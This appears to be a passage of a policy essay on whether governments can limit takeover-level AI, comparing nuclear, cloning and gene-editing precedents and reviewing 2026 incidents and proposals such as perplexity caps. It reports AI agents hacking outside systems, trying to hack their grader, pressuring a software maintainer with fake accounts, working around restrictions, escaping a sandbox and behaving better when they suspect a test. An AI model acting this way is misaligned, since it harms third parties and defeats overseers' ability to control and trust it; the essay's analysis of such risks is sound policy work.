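Alarm about nuclear weapons began with the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. By then five countries had tested a bomb, and the treaty let all five keep theirs. The other countries that joined promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections.

Nuclear nonproliferation has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and countries such as Japan and Germany could build them but rely on American protection instead.

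India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea committed the most serious violation. It joined in 1985, misled inspectors about its plutonium, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and outsiders learned how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors then gained wider powers.

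The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for an AI treaty between great powers, and optimists can fairly point out that bitter rivals agreed on it. But it limited the spread of a weapon that already existed. Nobody prevented the first bomb, or the second country's bomb four years later. An AI treaty on the same model would let the United States and China continue developing AI while everyone else stopped, so it would not prevent a takeover by an American or Chinese system.

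### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Governments have had more success in stopping human cloning before anyone used it. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within days, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning humans. Nineteen European countries signed a binding ban in January 1998, which took effect in 2001. A sect claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby but never offered evidence, and nobody is known to have cloned a human.

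Dolly is the kind of warning Barten hopes for. She harmed nobody, but she showed that a human clone might soon be possible. Governments still had time to forbid it, and they acted without waiting for a disaster.

The bans on human cloning forbade something that hardly anyone wanted, however. Cloning a person would endanger the child, earn very little money and have no military use. Even so, the US Congress failed to pass a ban. Nearly all its members opposed cloning babies, but they could not agree on whether to let scientists clone embryos for medical research. Lawmakers who all want to prevent an AI takeover could likewise deadlock over whether to allow the useful systems that come just before those capable of one.

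Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. Many European countries banned it by treaty before it was practical. In 2015, the year Chinese scientists first reported editing human embryos, the US Congress barred regulators from considering any trial of it that would lead to a pregnancy.

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos, despite the rules against it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a specific crime. He had needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not stop him, and the public found out because he wanted the work known. The scandal probably deterred imitators, though American start-ups have since raised money to study embryo editing. A rule that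 one determined scientist can break in secret would not protect against takeover-level AI, even if it deterred everyone else.

### Nuclear power

Accidents at nuclear power stations have led to some of the fastest and strictest limits on any technology. Germany shut down its oldest reactors within days of the Fukushima meltdown in March 2011, and by August it had a law to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during an energy crisis. Italians voted against nuclear power in November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, and their last reactors closed in 1990. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, American regulators tightened safety rules so much that new plants became slower and more expensive to build.

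These cases are evidence that alarm can lead to strong rules. Some critics think the rules were much too strong, because coal and gas replaced part of the lost electricity and their pollution kills far more people than nuclear power does. Germany could also act quickly because it already had a phase-out plan, which an earlier government had passed into law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima.

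Compliance was easy to check because nobody can hide a nuclear power station. The limits have weakened because governments changed their minds, not because anyone secretly broke them. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Japan has restarted some of its reactors.

These were also national decisions, and the world's reactors still produced a record amount of electricity in 2024. Germany gained the safety it wanted by closing its own reactors, whatever France and China did, but a country that gives up dangerous AI alone is still exposed to dangerous AI built elsewhere.

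### How does AI compare?

The eight cases differ on five features that plausibly affect whether a limit holds. The ratings are rough judgements. AI appears twice because its ratings depend heavily on how much compute a takeover-level system would need.

| Technology | Number of producers | Can outsiders spot violations? | Substitutes | Cost of abstaining | Military value | Did limits hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
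| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Few companies | Yes, after some delay | Good | Low | Very low | Yes, with one large violation |
| Nuclear weapons | Few states | Often | Protection by an ally | High for threatened states | Very high | Partly |
| Human cloning | Many laboratories could try | Rarely | Fertility treatment, adoption | Very low | None | Yes, so far |
| Heritable gene editing | Many laboratories | Rarely | Embryo screening | Low | Very low | Mostly |
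| Nuclear power | Few operators | Yes | Gas, coal, renewables | Moderate | Low | Yes, in some countries |
| Gain-of-function research | Many laboratories | Rarely | Safer experiments, for some questions | Low, except to researchers | Some | Few limits beyond funding |
| Biological weapons | Few states, but many could | Rarely | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Low for nuclear powers | Uncertain | Partly, with one huge violation |
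| Fossil fuels | Billions of users | Yes | Once poor, now improving | High | High | Only in some places |
| Takeover-level AI that needs huge data centres | Few companies | Usually | Weaker or specialised AI | Very high | Very high | – |
| Takeover-level AI that needs a few chips | Thousands of groups | Almost never | Weaker or specialised AI | Very high | Very high | – |

AI that needs huge data centres is like CFCs and nuclear power in having few producers, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a violator. In cost and military value, it is closer to fossil fuels and nuclear weapons. No limit has stopped the leading powers from building any technology in the table with very high military value.

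AI that needs only a few chips looks harder to limit than any of the eight technologies. Its producers would be as scattered and hard to monitor as gene-editing laboratories, but their product would be enormously valuable. Governments have kept cloning and gene editing rare mostly because few people want to do them, whereas many people would want a machine that can do almost any job.

Military value depends partly on what generals believe. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a takeover-level AI might turn on the country that built it. A government convinced of this would have much less reason to want one, just as the US government found biological weapons easier to give up because it doubted their usefulness. Greater awareness could change the odds in this way, as Barten hopes, but only if officials fear losing control of the AI more than they fear a rival getting it first.

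The substitutes are also better than they may seem. Doctors want a cure for cancer, and most don't care whether it comes from a superintelligence or from a specialised model that couldn't take over. If specialised systems can provide much of what people want from AI, people lose less by giving up the most dangerous kind. Companies that sell general-purpose AI will say specialised systems can't do this, and nobody knows yet whether that's true.

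Almost all these successes would fall short of what takeover-level AI requires. The ozone layer could survive six years of illegal emissions, and the world has so far survived four more nuclear powers than the treaty allows, but an AI takeover may not leave time to find the violator and tighten the rules.

### Do Byrnes's three cases prove anything?

Barten responded to these examples by asking for a failure rate. Three cases could establish little, even if Byrnes had picked them at random.

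Let p be the chance that alarm about a dangerous technology leads to an adequate limit, and suppose the cases are independent. The chance of three failures in a row is then (1 − p)³. That is 73% if p is 10%, and 12.5% if p is 50%, which is unusual but not very surprising. It falls below 5% only when p is above about 63%. Three failures in randomly chosen cases would therefore be evidence against great optimism, but they would not be enough to distinguish a hopeless task from one with even odds.

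Byrnes didn't pick the three cases at random. If governments had controlled 27 of 30 frightening technologies well, three random draws would all be failures only about once in 4,000 tries, but a pessimist looking for failures would find the same three every time. A reader who sees only those three cases can't work out the failure rate without knowing how the writer chose them. The same problem arises when an optimist mentions only ozone and cloning.

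Adding the other five cases doesn't fix the selection bias. Three of the eight are on a pessimist's list, and the other five are famous largely because governments restricted them. Any longer list would also be biased, because people forget technologies that were quietly abandoned after an early warning and alarms that never led to a bill or a negotiation.

Even with a fixed list of cases, the success rate depends on what counts as success. In at least seven of the eight cases (88%), some national government or the European Union adopted a binding rule. Gain-of-function research is the doubtful case, because the US government has restricted only its own funding. The rules kept the activity rare worldwide in about four cases (50%): CFCs, cloning, gene editing and the spread of nuclear weapons. Cloning is the only case (13%) in which nobody is known to have done what the rules forbid. This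 last standard is the closest to what preventing takeover-level AI would require.

The forecast depends just as much on the comparison class, the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Barten's class, government policies in general, has thousands of members, including seat-belt laws and bans on leaded petrol, so it would give a precise rate for mostly irrelevant cases. Technologies with very high military value are a much more relevant class, but the table contains only one, which is too few to estimate a meaningful rate. Between these extremes, forecasters will choose ozone-depleting chemicals as the comparison if they see AI as an industrial product, or nuclear weapons if they see it as a weapon, and that choice largely determines their conclusion.

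Researchers could make a fairer count by setting the rule for including cases before looking at how any of them turned out. The rule might be, for example, to include every technology that a national academy of sciences had warned might kill a million people. They could also define success in advance and have people who didn't know the hypothesis score the cases. The study would be useful, but the list would probably be short, and many of the cases would involve the same few governments in the same decades, so they wouldn't be independent. The result might be a range like 10% to 50%, which both men could accept.

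Byrnes's examples are more useful as a list of obstacles than as statistics. Gain-of-function research shows how reluctant governments are to outlaw something that scientists regard as basic research. The 2026 policy does little to change that, because private funders can still pay for the work. The same reluctance would matter most for the AI Byrnes expects, which would come out of small experiments. A treaty without inspections failed to stop secret laboratories, so an AI treaty needs inspections that a suspect can't veto, and projects large enough for inspectors to find. Voters feel carbon taxes every week, a problem that a limit on training runs could largely avoid.

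Barten's objection shows that three failures aren't enough to conclude that failure is nearly certain, but it doesn't support his own optimism. For that, he would need a case where governments gave up a technology before anyone had built it, even though the strongest armies and the richest companies both badly wanted it, and none of the eight cases meets that description.

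## What did governments and companies do as concern about AI rose in 2026?

Barten predicted that governments would have far stronger options once people became frightened of AI, and the events of 2026 partly test that prediction. AI systems caused several alarming incidents, polls showed that more people feared extinction, and from September onward company leaders and politicians had to respond in public.

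### The incidents

Much of the alarm came from a test at OpenAI in the summer, when a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

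In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so it could apparently recognise the harm and attack anyway.

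Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. That makes the improvement hard to interpret, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same result.

A forum post, *anthropic has some alignment problems*, mentions three times when a Claude model began hacking outside systems during an evaluation. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting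 and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

These incidents were mild warning shots. They showed real AI systems doing things that people had previously only imagined. But they did little damage, and many happened during tests, so the obvious remedy was to change the tests. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That should prevent another false tip to the police, but it doesn't change whatever made the model send one.

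### Companies pause some training and call for a slower pace

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. According to the forum post, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

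The two pauses are the best evidence from 2026 that alarm can lead a company to stop a training run. But no government ordered them, and each company could decide when to resume. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and was withholding another model, so its pause was probably short.

Amodei's essay, which appeared in mid-September, was the most prominent call for the whole industry to slow down. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are capable enough to learn from, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

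He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
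3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only Anthropic committed to anything in the essay, and only to the first step. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. The second step is harder, partly because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

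Amodei's "pacing" means that companies can keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. These evaluators would have no power to stop a training run, but they could fix one of the weaknesses in existing law, which is that officials may never hear about a dangerous model inside a company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has also begun publishing figures that evaluators could check. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute.

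Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Even if Amodei is sincere, a rule that the leading company designs may suit its own interests.

### The United Nations and the White House

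On 14 September, a day or two after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

Other governments took the subject more seriously at the UN General Assembly the following week. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the events. On Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 countries led by Norway and Finland declared that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing", the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better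 disclosure of incidents.

Some campaigners wanted much more. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to license AI systems before companies develop them, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, bar unsafe companies from its market, and halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself. Such licensing could prevent a training run from starting, which a declaration about human control cannot do. Andrea Miotti (2026), writing in Time magazine, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

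On 29 September, a week after rejecting international rules, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that he called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

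The accord's title is misleading because the companies did not promise to hold back superintelligence in the usual sense. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", so in official American usage the phrase now covers ordinary chatbots.

The accord also creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The signatories and the president's advisers already disagreed about what it meant. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. OpenAI launched products that same day designed to make AI more persistent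 and independent.

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). A task force can coordinate agencies' existing powers, but only Congress can give agencies new powers. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

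Trump's tone therefore changed much more than his policy. In two months he went from denying the danger to describing it as something to manage, which is roughly what Barten would expect from a politician facing a worried public. But self-policing and guardrails are compatible with opposing robust regulation, and none of these positions gives officials a new power to stop a training run.

Despite the US rivalry with China, the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline could help both governments react to an escaped AI. It could also give officials practice at sharing information, one of the early steps in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

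### Voters and a lawsuit

American voters imposed some of the year's few binding restrictions. On 3 November they voted against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

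The votes are weak evidence for Barten's view, because opponents of the data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes also do little to prevent takeover-level AI, since a company that loses in one town can build in another and continue training in its existing data centres. But if many more places blocked data centres, compute might grow more slowly, which would give governments more time whatever the voters' reasons.

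On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

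On paper, the lawsuit is the strongest response of the year because an injunction could stop a training run, but it is unlikely to succeed. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law normally have to show that they have lost money or property, and extinction is a future harm that everybody would share. A judge would also have to make what amounts to national technology policy under a law about business conduct. The case may also discourage executives from giving candid warnings if those warnings are used as evidence in court.

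### How OpenAI would limit AI

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

To place a limit, companies need something to measure, and OpenAI favours perplexity. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens,

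log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the next one, and so on. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Multiplied together, these come to 0.1, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.1)/3, or about 0.77. The perplexity itself is e^0.77, or about 2.15, which means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

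Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this number tracks something fundamental. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and in his view most of the methods that make AI useful only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his main figures:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity |
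|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

The differences look small. If OpenAI measured them per token with natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76, and would be about 50% in the last range. Pachocki thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

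Suppose the leading companies agreed on a first loss limit of 0.70. A company whose best model had a loss of 0.76 could keep training bigger or better models until one approached 0.70. It would then have to stop until it reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Developers track loss throughout a training run, so they could stop at the limit without waiting for tests of the finished model.

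A limit on FLOP goes out of date as training methods become more efficient, but a perplexity limit would still apply because a better method would also lower a model's perplexity. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is the threshold in California's SB 53, so a company could already build a leading model without reaching it.

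But to measure a model's perplexity, inspectors would need access to the model and a fresh set of texts to test it on. They couldn't detect it from satellite images or electricity use, so the limit could be enforced only on projects they already knew about.

OpenAI also left out details its proposal would need to work as a rule. Constantin notes that the company did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI published figures that help its competitors, and nobody could negotiate a numerical limit without a scale to measure it on. Altman has suggested that the companies could use perplexity to meet their White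 House accord promise to develop safety standards, so the accord, though vaguer than OpenAI's proposal, may at least have provided a place to discuss it.

### Anthropic's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to Pachocki's article by publishing the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called the article valuable and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought using loss as a limit had serious drawbacks.

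His main objection is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

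In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later. If companies had adopted a limit on loss in 2023, set just below GPT-4's, it would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period. But pretraining has since begun improving quickly again, so a limit today would probably restrict more progress.

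Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse but its abilities do not. In a crude version, a company could train a model never to produce the letter Z, so that it gives a probability of zero to every token containing one. A single Z in the test text would then make the model's perplexity infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but the model could still do almost anything else. Inspectors would catch that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Even without cheating, models are difficult to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

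He also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI progress both slower and more dangerous.

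In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. He used perplexity and release date to predict the scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on a general index of ability. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued with perplexity held fixed (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

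If the result holds for the leading companies, progress that would have taken one year would take about two. Ivanov considers that far from certain, because companies that could no longer lower perplexity would put their money into the later stages of training, which might then improve faster than they have so far. Still, the estimate supports a middle position between OpenAI and its critics. A perplexity limit could delay progress by a useful amount if companies obeyed it, but it could not keep AI below any particular level of ability.

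Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what makes a system able to take over, but they are harder to measure, and a model that can evade monitoring may be able to hide that ability in a test. Each additional measure also gives companies more to disagree about before they settle on a limit.

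In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. A legal speed limit might be the first American rule to restrict what a company does inside its own laboratory, but it is still an outline, with no sponsor or number attached.

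### Which responses could stop a training run?

| Response in 2026 | Who acted | Does it bind anyone? | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training | OpenAI and Anthropic | No, each company could resume | Yes, and it did |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Only by its own promise | No, but outsiders may learn of a danger sooner |
| Declaration on human control | 22 countries | No | No |
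| White House accord | Six companies and President Trump | "Morally" | No |
| Hotline with China | US and Chinese governments | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | President Trump | No new duty for developers | Only through powers that agencies already have |
| Local votes on data centres | Voters in ten states | Yes, locally | No, though they could slow the growth of compute |
| Lawsuit against five developers | Public Citizen and other nonprofits | Not unless a court rules for them | Yes, if a court grants an injunction |
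| Perplexity limits | OpenAI | No | Yes, if companies adopted and obeyed them |
| Broader set of measures | Anthropic, in Kaplan's reply | No | Only if companies attached limits to them |
| Principles for legislation | Amodei | Not unless Congress passes a law | Possibly, through the speed limits |

None of the binding responses can stop a training run, though some that are not yet binding could. Training stopped only when a company itself decided to stop it.

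### Is political will the bottleneck?

One explanation is that governments already know what to do but lack the will to do it. In the mid-2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of the French think tank CeSIA argues that an extra hour spent talking to policymakers now does more good than an extra hour spent on research. The essay describes four levels a policymaker can reach: knowing that serious people are worried, being convinced of the danger, pushing for action, and pushing for it even when it hurts them personally.

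Few seem to have got far. By the essay's count, 40 members of the US Congress, or about 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three have reached the highest level. The essay gives a doubling time of 5.5 months for the first number, but a rise from "a handful" in early 2023 to 40 implies a doubling time closer to a year. Of 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue on AI, 518 contained the word "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". A word search misses people who express the same worry differently, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

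Lobbying may explain part of this. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. American AI safety groups employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The essay also cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. A single meeting with a minister's adviser will therefore achieve almost nothing, so advocates have to repeat themselves for years.

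The essay's case for the value of political will rests partly on estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in a world like today's, where perhaps ten people in each company work on implementing safety measures. With a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown, he put it at about 7%, a reduction of 84%, though he now expects a smaller reduction. These are one person's judgements, but others also think that developers neglect safety measures they already know about. SaferAI, a group that rates the companies' safety practices, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic.

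The same ratings also count against the essay, because a company that adopted every good practice found anywhere in the industry would score only 59%, so existing knowledge would still leave a large gap. The agreement in Greenblatt's better scenario would need ways to verify what chips are doing, and hardly anyone works on those. Political will is a plausible bottleneck for controlling projects in large data centres, where inspectors already have workable methods, but a much less plausible one for controlling the cheap AI that Byrnes expects. The essay's author, who runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, advises readers to discount the argument accordingly.

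The events of the autumn only partly fit the essay. Presidents, prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General talked about controlling AI, which should have moved many officials up to the first or second level. Trump and the companies' chief executives had certainly heard the argument by the end of September. They kept building AI at or near the same pace because stopping alone would cost them money or, as they see it, give China an advantage. More conversations cannot remove that obstacle by themselves, but they might help if they persuaded enough people that everyone should stop together.

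### What would each side expect in 2027?

Optimists can point to how quickly the range of acceptable opinions changed. In 2023, politicians and companies dismissed a public letter calling for a pause. Three years later, the head of a leading AI company wants the industry to slow down, his main competitor proposes limits on superintelligence, and both companies have stopped some of their own training. Barten claimed that fear would give governments more options, and legislators now have several that hardly anyone powerful would have discussed in 2023.

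A pessimist would answer that companies wrote most of those options and that governments adopted none of the strong ones. On this reading, the accord and the talk of limits relieve public pressure without requiring much of anyone. Each incident leads to a repair, a report and a new product. It is also a bad sign that the public cannot see the companies' strongest models. Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 describes the November model as a marked advance on Fable 5.2, the best model the company sells.

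Three months is too short to show whether governments will adopt binding limits on AI training. Suppose an optimist had given a 20% chance that the EU, the United States or China would adopt one between late September and early December, and a pessimist had given 2%. None of them did. Someone who found the two views equally credible in September should now favour the pessimist by only about 55 to 45. Ordinary laws take years, but Britain passed its Coronavirus Act 55 days after the World Health Organization's warning. By 5 December, 75 days had passed since the UN panel's warning about AI without such a limit, which is long enough to conclude that governments did not treat it as an emergency of that kind.

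The full year of 2027 will be a better test of Barten's view. If Barten is right, there should be at least one law or agreement that year that lets an authority outside the company stop a training run. Before that, the companies would agree on a number for the first capability limit, and Congress would give embedded evaluators a legal right of access. A more serious incident would speed this up. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, wouldn't count, because the state adopted it before any of these incidents and it cannot stop a run.

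If Byrnes is right, there will be more declarations and perhaps a federal law about reporting. Companies will set the first limit above anything they were about to build, or loosen it when they reach it. The lawsuit will either still be in its early stages or be over, and people will be used to AI agents breaking into computers.

If the optimist gives a 60% chance of a binding limit in 2027 and the pessimist gives 10%, a year without one would lower the probability that the optimist is right from 45% to about 27%, and a year with one would raise it to about 83%. These percentages are invented. A real limit should be easy to recognise, because someone outside the company will have told it to stop a training run it wanted to finish, and the company will have complied.

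## Could strong limits on AI do more harm than good?

A government that could stop training runs might still make the world more dangerous. Byrnes and Barten agree that a little more awareness of existential risk would help now. Other writers fear that alarmed governments would race one another to develop AI, or that a pause would favour careless developers and give too much power to whoever enforced it.

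### Can awareness start a race?

According to an argument known as the "valley of doom", governments will understand that advanced AI would be enormously powerful well before they understand that nobody may be able to control it. Knowing how powerful it would be gives officials a reason to build it before a rival does. They have a reason to stop everyone, including their own companies, once they learn that it may be uncontrollable.

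When officials hardly think about superintelligence, ordinary worries about jobs, children or privacy can still slow AI down, as public unease slowed genetically modified crops in Europe. Moderately aware officials see AI as the technology that will decide which country dominates. They see the rival country, China or America, as the threat, and think slowing down means losing. Only very aware officials see that a takeover-level AI endangers the country that builds it. As awareness rises, safety therefore gets worse before it gets better, so a campaign that raises awareness only halfway could do harm.

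A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose a government values controlling the first superintelligence at +1, a rival country controlling it at −1, and humans losing control of it at −5. The government believes that any superintelligence has a probability p of escaping control, and that if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first.

| What happens | Value if p is 10% | Value if p is 30% |
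|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only this government races | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Both race | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Only the rival races | −1.4 | −2.2 |

When p is 10%, the government does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. At 30%, it would rather nobody raced, but it will still race if it expects its rival to. Its preference changes when 1 − p = 5p, which puts p at about 17%. These numbers are invented, and a government that valued losing control at −50 would reach that point at about 2%. Fear can make an agreement worth keeping, but each side also has to believe that the other is keeping it, so more fear without verification might change very little.

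Nuclear history includes both an arms race and an agreed limit. In 1946 both superpowers knew how dangerous the bomb was and raced anyway. In 1972 they agreed to give up most missile defences, partly because each expected the other to build more missiles in response to new defences. Military planners accepted this limit for reasons of national security.

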